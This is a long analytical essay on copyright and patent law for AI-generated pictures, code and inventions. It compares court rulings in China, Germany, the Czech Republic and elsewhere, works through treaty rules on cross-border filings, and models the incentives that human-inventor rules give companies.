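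Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* describes an easier case, a criminal prosecution in Guangzhou. Two people had recorded and resold more than 1,700 short dramas that a company had made with AI tools, and they argued that copyright did not cover automated output. The court disagreed because the makers had supplied original scripts and plot outlines as well as detailed prompts. It gave the defendants suspended sentences of eight months. A script is a literary work by itself, so the verdict offers little guidance on people who contribute only prompts.

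### The Supreme People's Court leaves the question open

None of these judgments binds other courts. The Shanghai High People's Court has listed the prompt ruling among its "typical cases", which guide judges but are not precedents. In April 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest, said it was drafting guidance on AI disputes, and one of its vice-presidents mentioned cases on AI-generated content as a concern (Cao 2026, *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*).

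The guidance appeared on 7 September, and its 24 articles do not say whether AI output can have copyright. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, explained that opinions had differed widely during drafting and that judges needed more experience first, as China Youth Daily (2026) reported. In a commentary, the court's staff agree that a work needs a human creator, originality and some form of expression, but call it highly contested whether AI output can meet these conditions. They add that no country has yet made a rule on this, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service. Britain, however, has a rule for computer-generated works.

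The guidance does settle the equivalent question for patents. A person who uses AI counts as the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention, and an invention to which no human contributed substantially cannot be patented. So the judges could agree on how much a human must contribute to an invention, but not to a picture.

According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the document is a statement of judicial policy with less formal standing than legislation or an official judicial interpretation, but lower courts will take it seriously. It leaves those courts to keep deciding copyright questions case by case. The Supreme People's Court (2026) noted in its announcement that the national five-year plan calls for exploring rules on who owns AI output, so legislation may eventually settle the question.

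### The author's own intellectual creation

Each country in the European Union has its own copyright act, but the Union's Court of Justice has given the word "work" a single meaning for all of them. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, a test that British courts took over from the Union. Only the elements that express this creation qualify. If technical considerations, rules or other constraints left no room for free and creative choices, the result is not original, however much labour it took. The Court of Justice developed this test in disputes over things such as football fixture lists and clothing designs, so national judges have had to work out how it applies to prompts.

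The Municipal Court in Prague did so first, in October 2023. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a contract, with only their hands visible, and another website had copied it. He offered little evidence beyond his own word that he had written the prompt, and the judge held that he had not proved his authorship. She also thought the picture was not a work, because no person had created it, and that the prompt was at most an idea. The claimant had one short prompt and almost no evidence, so he would probably have lost in Zhangjiagang too.

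The claimant in Munich was much better prepared. He had used generative AI to make three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own site. The two men had argued beforehand about whether copyright covers AI output. The judge suspected that they were litigating partly out of academic interest, but decided the case on 13 February 2026 in AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026). The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who carves a little, checks the stone against the idea in his head and carves again.

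The judge accepted that prompting can make someone an author, even when the person's influence comes in stages. However, the creative elements in the prompts must "dominate" the output so strongly that the whole object counts as the author's own original creation. Open-ended instructions are not enough, even if there are many of them, and neither is choosing one result from several. The claimant has to prove the creative contribution. All three logos failed:

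| Logo | What the claimant did | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a floating law book | Two lines asking for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website of legal texts | No creative decision visible |
| Envelope in front of a columned building | One tested prompt of 1,700 characters | Mostly general wishes, with lists of options for the system to choose from |
| Handshake and bell | A short prompt, a choice among four results, then a series of revisions | Revisions fixed errors or made slight or vague changes to what the system had designed |

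A prompt's length is weak evidence of authorship, as the envelope prompt shows. The user asked for an "original, abstract logo" and left the system to select any other suitable colours. The judge compared the prompt to a written commission for a human designer, a comparison the Beijing judges had rejected.

The decision on the handshake is less convincing. The claimant had specified darker skin for the hand in the suit sleeve and lighter skin for the other, to represent diversity. This choice about the logo's meaning is visible in the result. The judge acknowledged that some instructions were detailed but found that they only slightly influenced features the system had already designed. The Court of Justice decisions cited in the judgment require a creation to express free and creative choices, but they do not require those choices to dominate the picture, a standard that many casual photographs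 would probably not meet.

Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* calls this the first German ruling on a prompter's claim to the output and a "foundational blueprint". The quoted phrase is generous, because the decision came from a local court, the lowest level of the German system, and binds nobody outside the case.

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI, taking the position that fully AI-generated content should remain outside copyright. The resolution would not have decided the Munich case, because the claimant's whole argument was that he had generated the logos together with the system.

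### Three prompts and twenty revisions

Suppose Mira, a graphic designer, makes a poster with an image generator. In her first prompt, she asks for a lighthouse in a storm in the style of an old travel poster. In the second, she places the viewer in a rowing boat at water level, with the lighthouse at the left edge and its beam falling on another tower that is dark. In the third, she limits the picture to three colours and uses yellow only for the beam.

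She then makes twenty revisions. Seven fix mistakes, such as a bent railing, and seven ask for general improvements, such as a more dramatic sky. The other six are specific decisions, including one to turn the nearest waves into the rooftops of a drowned village.

Under the reasoning in *Li v. Liu*, Mira is the author, because she did the same kinds of things as Li, did more of them and wrote all the words herself. Since 2025, though, she also has to prove what she did. She is in a good position if she kept the whole history, but if she has only the first prompt and the finished poster, her case looks much like Feng's, because she can't prove the twenty revisions.

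A judge who followed the Munich ruling would disregard fourteen of the revisions, because correcting errors is routine work and a request for more drama leaves the decision to the system. The second and third prompts and the six specific revisions would remain, as free choices that are visible in the poster. Mira would argue that the dark tower, the yellow beam and the drowned village make her the picture's author. The other side would answer that these are ideas, which anyone may use, and that the system determined how the tower, the water and the roofs look. The outcome is uncertain, but she has a much better case than the man with the handshake logo.

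If all three prompts and all twenty revisions were general, the user would almost certainly lose in Munich. She might still have won in Beijing in 2023, because the judges there gave weight to the process of adjustment itself.

Keeping complete records would not help her everywhere. The Munich claimant filed his full prompt history, and the judge quoted from it to show how much he had left to the system.

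### Whether the courts disagree about law or facts

Much of the difference between the Chinese rulings comes from the facts. The courts in Beijing, Changshu and Zhangjiagang all asked whether a person had put original intellectual input into the picture, and a claimant who had made rounds of revisions did better than one who had written a single-line prompt. However, the demand for records made while the picture was being created changes the law of evidence, and it could cause a claimant who did everything Li did to lose.

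The Beijing and Munich courts disagree about the law. The handshake logo would probably have qualified under *Li v. Liu*, because the user wrote a prompt, chose among four results and made many adjustments. Li's portrait would probably have failed in Munich, because most of his terms described a general photographic style and the model determined what the woman looked like. Both courts look for a person's own choices in the result, but the Beijing court accepted choices that guided a picture the model generated, while the Munich court required them to dominate the result.

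Chinese judges evidently have the same disagreement. If they had differed only over what particular claimants did, the Supreme People's Court could have stated the rule in September and left the lower courts to apply it.

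## What one invention and one picture get in each country, and whether choosing a country helps

Suppose an engineer called Nora trains an AI system on material she chose and leaves it running without a task. In its output she finds a design for a new valve and a picture of a harbour. She sees that both are worth having, but she contributed nothing to how the valve works or how the picture looks. She owns the system, and she tells every office and court exactly what happened.

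### The valve

If the valve is new and not obvious, her prospects depend mostly on how Thaler's applications fared. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), a compilation of national rulings, records that they also failed in Canada, China, India, Israel and New Zealand.

| Place | Who can be the inventor | Does Nora get a patent? | Owner | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
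| South Africa | The machine, in the one case so far | Yes, without examination | Nora | Barely. The office gave no reasons, and a court would probably revoke the patent |
| Germany | A human who significantly influenced the result | Probably, if she names herself | Nora | The top civil court approved the form but left the threshold open |
| Switzerland | A human, on the strength of training the system and recognising the result | Probably, if she names herself | Nora | One ruling, below the Federal Supreme Court |
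| European Patent Office (EPO) | A human | No, if her papers credit the machine | Nobody | Appeal boards refused Thaler in 2021 and 2026 |
| Britain | The human who devised it | No | Nobody | Supreme Court, 2023 |
| United States | The human who conceived it | No | Nobody | Firm on machines, open on how much a human must do |
| Australia | A human | No | Nobody | Full Court, 2022. The High Court declined the appeal |
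| Japan and South Korea | A human | No | Nobody | Appeal courts in both countries agree |
| China | A human who contributed creatively | No | Nobody | Supreme People's Court guidance, 2026 |
| India | A human | No | Nobody | Patent office order, April 2026 |
| Canada | A human | No | Nobody | Patent office decision, 2025. Thaler has appealed |
| Israel | A human, though the form need not name one | No, if she says a machine invented it | Nobody | District court, 2025 |
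| New Zealand | A human | No | Nobody | High Court, 2023 |

The German entry reflects the most generous reading of an unclear ruling. WIPO summarises two commentaries by the patent scholar Daria Kim, who objects that the German courts never examined whether Thaler was the inventor. A later court that examined Nora's role might find that she influenced the valve too little to count as its inventor.

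Several of the refusals happen because Nora is open about the AI's role. If she named only herself as inventor, Britain and the EPO would not check whether that was true. Israel does not ask for an inventor's name. Applicants there only have to state whether their right to the invention comes from law, transfer or agreement, and the law presumes that whoever files owns the invention until someone proves otherwise. Thaler lost in Israel because he had told the office that a machine was the inventor.

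### The picture

| Place | Who can be the author | Does copyright arise? | Owner | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | The person who causes the work to be created | Yes | Nora | Registrar's order of August 2026, under appeal |
| Britain | The person who made the necessary arrangements | Probably, for 50 years | Nora | Largely untested, and the government prefers repeal |
| New Zealand | As in Britain | Probably, for 50 years | Nora | Largely untested |
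| Ireland | As in Britain | Doubtful, because of the EU's originality test | Nora, if it arises | Untested |
| United States | A human | No | Nobody | Federal appeals court, 2025. The Supreme Court declined the appeal |
| China | A human whose own choices the picture expresses | Probably not, since she made none | Nobody | Courts decide case by case |
| Germany | A human whose choices dominate the picture | No | Nobody | One ruling by a local court |

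Naming a machine as the inventor or author gets its owner a right in only one row of the two tables. Everywhere else, Nora's result depends on whether the law will treat her as the inventor or author, and a country's rule for patents does not predict its rule for copyright. In Germany she would probably get a patent on the valve but no copyright in the picture, because the low threshold there applies only to inventors. In Britain she would probably get copyright in the picture but no patent on the valve, because the attribution rule there applies only to copyright.

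Thaler also got opposite results in India. The patent office rejected his application on 15 April 2026. It held that an inventor must be legally able to hold and assign rights, and added that he had not overcome its objections on inventive step. Four and a half months later, the copyright office found that he was the author of his picture.

Because the results differ so much, a filer might hope to obtain a right in a lenient country and use it in a strict one. International treaties determine how far this can work, and their rules differ for patents and copyright.

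### What a patent filing carries abroad

Article 4bis of the Paris Convention of 1883, still the basic treaty on foreign patent filings, makes patents in different countries independent of one another. A South African grant does not oblige any other office to grant a patent, and if a court in Pretoria revoked the South African patent, a German patent on the same valve would stand.

The Convention does let Nora use her first filing date in other member countries if she files there within twelve months. The later offices then judge her invention as of that date. This right of priority belongs to whoever made the first filing, or to their successor. It survives even if the first office refuses the application, and the Convention does not make it depend on who the inventor was.

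Under the USPTO's 2025 notice, a U.S. patent application can claim the date of an earlier application only if the two share at least one inventor who is a natural person. The same rule applies to design and plant patents. A first filing that names only a machine as inventor therefore cannot give a later U.S. application an earlier date.

Suppose Nora files in South Africa in March and names the machine as the inventor. In June a rival publishes a description of a very similar valve. The following January she files in the United States and names herself. Unless she can claim priority from the South African filing, the rival's publication counts as prior art, and her US application will probably fail even if an examiner accepts her as the inventor.

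Nora could argue that the American rule conflicts with the Convention, which gives priority to the filer. She would have trouble winning with that argument, because the Federal Circuit has held that the Convention has no direct effect in American law.

Thaler lost a filing date in Britain in a different way. WIPO notes that the High Court treated his earlier British application as withdrawn on 17 June 2021, the day after the deadline for naming an inventor. The new application he split off from it in 2022 could not rely on the earlier date. Losing the date usually prevents a patent, because offices publish an application about eighteen months after the first filing. By the time the dispute over the inventor ends, the applicant's own publication is prior art against any new application. Some countries, including the United States, disregard an inventor's own disclosures for a year, but most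 of Europe does not.

### A family with different inventors

Lawyers call the patents that protect one invention in several countries a family. The members can name different inventors for honest reasons, because the claims may differ between countries, and so may the test for who counts as an inventor. A colleague who chose Nora's training data might be an inventor in Switzerland and not in the United States. Most countries also let applicants correct a mistake in naming inventors.

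The consequences of naming the wrong person vary a great deal. A survey that WIPO compiled from thirteen governments' answers, together with its account of American law, gives this range:

- In Morocco, nobody can have a patent revoked because it names the wrong inventor or belongs to the wrong owner.
- In Finland, a wrong name is not by itself a ground for revocation.
- In Canada, a wrong name could in theory invalidate a patent, but courts are unlikely to go that far unless the applicant meant to mislead.
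- In Japan and South Korea, a patent is open to invalidation if the owner was not entitled to it.
- In the United States, a patent is invalid if it names more or fewer people than the true inventors and the owner cannot correct the list.

For someone like Nora, these differences matter more than the DABUS rulings, because nearly every office will accept her name. She needs to know whether a competitor can later use her real role against her.

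Although the patents in a family are legally independent, a statement made in one country is evidence in all of them. In the EPO's second refusal, for example, the examiners refused the application in November 2024 because its papers contradicted each other. Thaler had named himself as inventor on the form, but an attached note said that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor by the traditional criteria. On appeal he offered, among other versions, a note in German saying that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, which is essentially the wording that Germany's courts had accepted. The board rejected that version in February 2026. It declined to consider another version, with his name and no note, because he had raised it so late.

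The German courts therefore accepted the same sentence that the EPO rejected, although a patent obtained through either route can cover Germany. An applicant who wants to disclose the machine's role has a reason to file nationally in Germany, but a German patent would not cover the other countries that a European patent could.

An American competitor would especially benefit from a patent family that names different inventors in different countries. If Nora's South African patent names a machine as the valve's inventor and her American patent names her, the competitor can use the first as an admission against the second. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to be consistent across jurisdictions. This is sound advice, but it encourages them to follow the strictest country's test, since a list of inventors that satisfies American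 law will usually satisfy the others.

### What copyright carries abroad

Copyright needs no filing, so Nora has no filing date to secure. Under the Berne Convention's rule of national treatment, each member country must give authors from other member countries the rights it gives its own nationals. Article 5(2) makes that protection independent of whether the work is protected in its country of origin. If Nora is American and a British magazine prints her harbour picture, British law decides whether she has a claim, and the US refusal is irrelevant.

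The Convention protects "authors" without defining the word. A country with a special rule for works that have no human author might argue that these works fall outside the Convention and that it owes foreigners no protection for them. The British Act does not distinguish between domestic and foreign works in this way, so the question has not mattered so far.

A work's country of origin can still affect how long protection lasts. Under the comparison of terms in Article 7(8), the term is set by the country where the owner claims protection, but it cannot exceed the term in the country of origin unless the first country's law says otherwise. For a published work, the country of origin is generally where it first appeared. If Nora first publishes the harbour picture in the United States, where it has no copyright, a copyist elsewhere might argue that the American term, and therefore the cap,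 is zero. The argument looks weak, because a refusal of protection is not a short term and Article 5(2) makes protection independent of the country of origin, but the text does not rule it out. British law avoids the problem by exempting computer-generated works from the comparison.

Who owns the copyright is a separate question, and countries differ on which law decides it. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a Russian-language newspaper in New York had copied articles from Russian newspapers. A federal appeals court in New York applied Russian law to decide who owned the articles, because Russia had the closest connection with them, and American law to decide whether the copying infringed. A 2010 Chinese statute instead applies the law of the place where the owner seeks protection to both ownership and the content of the right.

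First publishing the harbour picture in India would not help Nora claim copyright in the United States. An American judge might look to Indian law to decide who owns the picture, and find that she does, but would still apply American law to decide whether it qualifies for copyright. In *Bridgeman v. Corel* (1999), a New York court applied American law to decide whether a British company's photographs of old paintings were original, and found that they were not.

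### Which moves work

Nora's options come down to these:

1. She files first in South Africa and names the machine. She probably gets a patent there and can act against valves that a rival makes, sells or imports in the country. If she sues, the rival will attack the patent and probably win.
2. She relies on the South African date elsewhere. The United States refuses it. Other countries may accept the date, but they still want a human inventor, and her own first filing says that there was none.
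3. She names the machine and herself together in South Africa. The USPTO accepts the date, provided the American form lists only her. The patent is still invalid if she did not conceive the valve.
4. She applies directly in Germany and Switzerland under her own name and describes what she did. This is her best honest move. It gives her rights in two countries.
5. She first publishes the harbour in Britain or India. She would have had copyright in both places anyway, but she disposes of the argument about a term of zero.
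6. She sues in London over copies sold in New York. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, in a dispute over *Star Wars* helmets, that English judges can hear claims about foreign copyright. They apply the foreign law, though, so her claim fails.
7. She moves her company to a friendlier country or transfers her rights to a company there. The transfer passes on only the rights she already has in each country.

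Nora's choice of where to file or sue makes little difference to most copying, because a right stops copying only in countries where it exists. A German patent is worth having if rivals make or sell valves in Germany, wherever they design them. A South African patent can't stop a factory in Ohio from supplying customers in Texas. Nora should therefore choose countries by where copying is likely, as any other patent applicant would.

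She may not be free to choose where to file first. WIPO's *Study on the Conditions of Foreign Filing, and Challenges for Innovators* (2026), which draws on answers from 47 countries and two regional offices, describes rules that require a domestic filing or official permission before an application goes abroad, mainly so that officials can check for military secrets. The United States, for example, requires a licence to file abroad first for inventions made in the country. If a machine runs on rented servers, people could dispute where it made an invention.

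### Evidence that anyone does this

There is very little evidence of anyone choosing a country in order to name an AI as inventor. The 2023 edition of WIPO's compilation called the DABUS applications the only concrete case up to then of anyone claiming an AI system as an inventor. WIPO asked its members for new cases in 2025 and again in 2026, and its updated section on rulings still covers only Thaler. He was hardly looking for a favorable country either, since he filed to get rulings. In Singapore, one of the few offices where his application got past the formalities, the register lists it as abandoned since September 2023.

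The British government found little use of its copyright rule on computer-generated works, so probably few foreigners are seeking it out, although any who did would be hard to detect.

An applicant who used AI heavily could name an employee as the inventor and file in a country where competitors cannot challenge that name, and the filing would look like any other. The lack of machine-named filings therefore does not rule out that companies choose countries this way. They may be doing so already, but it is more likely that they file where they always have. Naming a human is easy and works almost everywhere, so they would gain little by looking for a country that accepts a machine.

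### Whether countries should agree on one rule

The World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement does not define inventors. The Paris Convention gives the inventor a right to be named as such in the patent, which countries added in London in 1934, but it leaves the question of who the inventor is to national law.

The practical case for harmonisation comes from cross-border research. A team in Zurich, Boston and Tokyo that uses one AI system must identify its inventors under three legal tests, and a list that is correct under Swiss law can invalidate the US patent. Applicants can also lose their US priority date by telling another patent office the truth about inventorship. A weaker argument is that countries may otherwise loosen their rules to compete for filings. Nobody has shown that filings move for this reason, and a country that loosens its rules gives rights over its own market to foreigners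 as well as to its citizens.

The case against harmonisation starts with the fact that countries hardly need a treaty on whether a machine can be named as an inventor, because almost all of them already refuse. They still have to settle how much a human must do, and they never agreed on that even for inventions made without AI. They also don't yet know which answer works best. In *Implications of AI Patentability for Innovation Policy*, a talk to WIPO's patent committee, Kim (2025) stressed that patents both help and hinder innovation, and that the costs and benefits differ between general-purpose tools and specific applications. She warned on a slide, "Beware of generalisations". A treaty would set one rule for drug makers and electronics firms alike, and treaties are slow to change.

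According to WIPO, the right to be named in the patent came out of a campaign at the International Labour Organization that also sought fair pay for employees who invent things. Delegates to the 1934 conference adopted that right without opposition, but they could not agree on employee inventions and left them out. Talks today might end the same way, with countries readily agreeing that inventors are human but not on who gets the patent when the human did little. A narrower agreement would be more useful and easier to reach. Countries could agree that applicants keep the date of their first filing, whatever they wrote in it about a machine, and let each office apply its own test of inventorship.

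WIPO is not negotiating even that. In 2022 its patent committee asked for a regularly updated compilation of how countries handle AI and inventorship. The compilation mainly covers what the law is, rather than what it ought to be. Its opening chapters, unchanged since 2023, call a completely autonomous invention "merely of theoretical interest". According to WIPO's summary, experts exchanged views on legal and policy options at the committee's November 2025 session. WIPO's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for the meeting of 2 to 6 November 2026 lists another exchange and an update on the DABUS cases, both under patent quality, but no treaty text.

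This is typical of the patent committee. KEI's *WIPO General Assembly 2025* (2025), a statement by an advocacy group that follows the agency closely, notes that the patent committee shares information while the copyright committee struggles to set norms. Neither committee is likely to reach a quick agreement on AI.

Most recently, WIPO held its first Global Forum on IP and AI in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026, covering authorship, inventorship and the training of AI systems. Xinhua (2026) reported that participants generally thought AI was challenging the concepts of author and inventor, and that the system needed a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. Daren Tang, WIPO's director general, asked what the system should protect and reward in the age of AI, and pointed to practical tools such as watermarks, metadata and licensing models. WIPO plans to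 hold the forum every year so that governments and others can exchange views.

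## What the rules do to the incentive to keep humans involved

A company that names a human as inventor still has to decide how much of the work that person does. The human-only rule gives rights only to output that a person helped to make, so it should give companies a reason to keep people in inventive and creative work, even where AI could do it alone.

Ryan Abbott, who leads Thaler's legal campaign, accepts that the rule works this way but objects to it. In written answers to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Abbott (2023) listed the refusal to patent AI-generated inventions as a case in which the law artificially favours human work. He said payroll taxes favour AI, because a business pays them on its staff but not on an AI system that does the same job.

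### Four responses

A company whose AI system could produce an invention by itself has four options under the human-only rule:

- **Add a real human contribution.** A chemist specifies the target and the mechanism before the search starts, or changes the result substantially.
- **Name a human who contributed nothing.** The form looks the same.
- **Keep the invention secret.**
- **Do without a right.** The company sells the product and relies on being first, or publishes the design so that nobody else can patent it.

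Involving a human helps a patent application most if it happens before the AI's search begins. U.S. law requires an inventor to have conceived what the patent claims, so a scientist who joins after the AI has finished can probably support a patent only on what she changes.

Secrecy is not always possible. *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023) gives drugs as an example of a product that rivals can easily analyse and copy. A factory process is easier to hide. In copyright, secrecy rarely helps, because a picture or a novel earns money only when people see it. Software is the main exception, since a company can sell access to a program without revealing its code.

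### A patent worth 10 million

Suppose a company has invented a new industrial catalyst. A patent on it is worth 10 million, while secrecy is worth 3 million because rivals will work out the recipe in a few years. A real contribution from a chemist costs 0.3 million in salary and delay. If the company names a chemist who did nothing and a rival exposes this, the company loses the patent and another 1 million in legal costs and damage to its reputation. The chance of exposure is *p*.

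| Response | Expected value, in millions |
|---|---|
| Add a real human contribution | 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 |
| Name a human who contributed nothing | 10 − 11*p* |
| Keep the invention secret | 3 |
| Do without a right | 0, beyond the profit from being first |

The false name brings in 10 million if nobody finds out and loses 1 million if somebody does, which gives the average in the table. Adding the chemist is worth more than the false name once 11*p* exceeds 0.3, which happens when the chance of exposure passes about 2.7 per cent. Adding her is also worth more than secrecy unless her contribution costs more than 7 million. The false name is worth more than secrecy until the chance of exposure reaches about 64 per cent, so a company that will not pay for a real contribution has a much stronger financial reason to lie than to keep quiet.

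To expose a false name, a rival must first get into a dispute with the company and then find the evidence. If one patent in twenty leads to a dispute in which the other side sees the records, and half of those disputes bring out the truth, the chance of exposure is 2.5 per cent. That is just below the 2.7 per cent threshold, so the company does slightly better by giving a false name.

The threshold depends on the patent's value and on when exposure comes. It rises to 15 per cent for a patent worth 1 million and falls to 0.3 per cent for one worth 100 million. Rivals also have more reason to challenge valuable patents, so the rule should do most to keep people involved in the most valuable inventions and least in routine ones. If exposure comes after the company has earned half of the 10 million, it has less to lose and the threshold rises to 5 per cent.

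Uncertainty about the law weakens the incentive, because honest companies can lose their patents too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will find the chemist's real contribution too small. Adding her is then worth only 8.7 million, which is better than using a false name only if the chance of exposure is above about 12 per cent. A stricter test would also raise this threshold, to about 18 per cent if the law demanded so much of the chemist that her contribution cost 2 million. Honest companies would employ more people, but other companies would have more to gain by lying.

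The calculation leaves out people's reluctance to lie. American inventors sign a sworn statement, and a false one can be a crime, so a chemist may refuse to claim an invention that isn't hers. Self-deception is probably more common than fraud. A chemist who typed a general prompt and then tested the catalyst the AI suggested may sincerely believe that she invented it.

### How an attribution rule removes the gain

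Under the human-only rule, adding a chemist instead of keeping the catalyst secret was worth an extra 6.7 million. Under an attribution rule, the company can name the person who ran or owned the system and receive the full 10 million, or 9.7 million if it also pays the chemist. It will therefore hire her only if she adds more to the catalyst's value than she costs. It also has no reason to make up a human contribution or keep the recipe secret. The machine-named rule has the same effect, provided the patent is secure.

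A rule that only humans can be inventors gives companies little reason to keep humans involved if nobody can enforce it. In Britain and Germany, competitors usually cannot challenge the named inventor, so a company that says nothing about its AI system faces little risk. Switzerland may accept as inventor a person who helped train the system and recognised what it had found, which could take a chemist a few days. The incentive to pay for substantial human work therefore comes mainly from American law, and more weakly from Japanese and South Korean law. It also affects companies elsewhere, because many of them want an American patent and need a list of inventors that will hold up in an American lawsuit.

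An American magazine that wants to stop others copying an AI-generated illustration needs a person to rework it. A British magazine can probably rely on Britain's rule for computer-generated works instead. If Britain repealed that rule, its publishers would have more reason to pay illustrators, at least for pictures that others might copy.

### What people disclose

No survey appears to measure how often applicants name an inventor who contributed nothing, and respondents would have to admit to doing so. Research on writers gives some indirect evidence. According to the studies reviewed in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025), writers are far less likely to disclose or credit an AI system than a human collaborator, which researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that some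 students rewrite the tone of AI text to hide its source. These writers did not risk losing a patent, so their behaviour shows only how readily people leave out an AI system when nobody checks.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a similar choice on content platforms, where creators must label AI material but the platform detects only some of the violations. Viewers value labelled work less and punish creators whom the platform catches. In the model, self-disclosure is optimal only when AI material is valuable but not dominant and the cost savings are substantial but not overwhelming. Patent applicants have more reason to conceal, because in most countries they cannot get a patent if they honestly state that a machine made the whole invention.

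Law firms advise their clients accordingly. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* tells company lawyers not to state in a patent application that AI generated the invention or identified the solution. It also tells them to record the human contribution rigorously and to "map" inventions that rely heavily on AI to a human's conception. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends organising research so that the inventors are easy to identify.

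This is good advice for a company whose chemist really conceived the invention. But "mapping" could mean bringing a chemist in early or looking for one afterwards, and leaving AI out of the application protects honest and dishonest applicants equally. Readers of the published patent cannot tell which kind of applicant filed it.

### Records, contracts and prices

Companies can make false naming harder by changing their internal forms. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰* (Yam News, 2026) summarises an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, which suggests that invention report forms ask staff whether they used AI. If they did, they should supply prompts specific enough to show that the system only carried out their instructions. If the prompts were general, the company needs evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. The firm expects patent defendants to argue often that an invention had no human inventor.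 It also warns, based on *Fortress Iron*, that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent.

Good records help a company only if the human contribution was real. Sterne Kessler recommends noting, as the work happens, what the person conceived, how they used the AI system and how they refined its output. If the person contributed nothing, the same notes would show that to a rival. Nixon Peabody adds that staff who use public AI tools may damage the company's trade secrets and leave records that an opponent can obtain in court. A company that plans to falsely name a person as the inventor therefore has a reason to keep as few records as possible.

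Many companies have not yet decided how to respond to these rules. Their retention policies cover laboratory notebooks and experimental results but were not designed for AI, according to McDonald Hopkins' *AI-assisted inventions*. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Lawyers Are Shields Protecting Inventions From AI Misuse* (2026) warns that problems with inventorship and public disclosure can begin when clients use AI tools to write their first description of an invention. Quinn (2026), in *When AI Adoption Outpaces IP Protection*, finds that many companies are adopting AI faster than their governance, contracts and intellectual property reviews can handle.

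The available figures come mostly from software. *DevLicOps* (2025) cites a survey by the security firm Checkmarx in which 29% of companies had any form of AI governance, and another survey in which 60% of organisations had no formal process for assessing code from AI assistants. Checkmarx sells security products, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the other survey also found them.

Suppliers' contracts do not solve the problem. In its terms for schools, Anthropic assigns to the customer its "right, title and interest (if any)" in what the model produces. The "if any" is necessary because a supplier cannot transfer a right that the law never created. Contracts with staff can fail in a similar way. Goyal (2026) argues in *Invisible Clause* that AI-generated content is breaking the standard agreements by which Indian companies acquire rights from employees and consultants, and imagines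 a buyer's lawyers discovering this during the purchase of a start-up. Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to rewrite such agreements to expressly cover work done with AI.

Buyers may do more than rivals to enforce the rule, because rivals sue over only a few patents, whereas a careful buyer can check every one that matters to a deal. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, proposes pricing doubt about who made an AI-assisted invention as a separate risk. Suppose the buyer of the catalyst patent sees a 20 per cent chance that a court would find no human inventor, which makes the patent worth 8 million to that buyer. If records from the chemist's work reduce the chance to 5 per cent, the patent is worth 9.5 million. The records have added 1.5 million, five times what her contribution cost.

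### Software, where the rule has had little pull

Programming is the best test of this incentive so far, because copyright matters to the industry and AI now writes much of the code. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026), a legal academic's blog post, cites Microsoft's early 2025 estimate that AI had generated 20 to 30% of the code in its repositories. It also cites two figures from 2026: Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code, and an OpenAI executive put the share at his company at roughly 80%. At the payments company Stripe, agents complete more than 1,300 code changes a week that contain nothing written by a human, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI.

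Code without a human author may have no copyright. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) says that such code is in effect in the public domain and that developers often overlook this. One practitioner quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) believed that code taken from AI doesn't belong to the person who takes it until they modify it. This is partly right in the United States, where copyright would cover the modifications but not the rest. A 2025 survey of 574 developers, summarised in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), found that opinions on the legal issues varied widely and that many developers had no formal legal guidance.

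Doubt about copyright in AI-generated code has not kept people writing code by hand. Software companies can often keep their source code secret easily, and writing it by hand is much slower. Customers also pay for updates, support and hosting, which someone who copies the code cannot easily reproduce. So losing copyright in many pieces of code may cost a company less than paying the programmers it would need to keep it.

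Companies may also think they still have copyright. Engineers choose the overall design and decide how the pieces fit together, and the US Copyright Office has registered human arrangements of AI-generated pictures. Guadamuz notes that the best-known refusals of copyright all come from the United States, and suggests that existing law may already protect such code. He also warns that a lack of protection would affect licensing, company valuations, mergers and funding.

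Open-source projects have the most reason to worry. Many publish their code on condition that anyone who distributes a modified version shares the changes, and a copyright licence makes that condition binding. Because their code is public, they cannot rely on secrecy instead. Even so, Guadamuz notes that Linus Torvalds and Eric S. Raymond, two of the movement's leading figures, have publicly supported programming with AI.

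### An algorithm that its authors credit to a machine

Mathematicians and computer scientists have been much more open about AI's role in their work than patent applicants are advised to be. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", the model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then verified the result, simplified it and clarified the explanation.

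Copyright is the easier part of the case. It covers the paper's wording but not the algorithm, so the three can own whatever text they wrote, while anyone may use the method.

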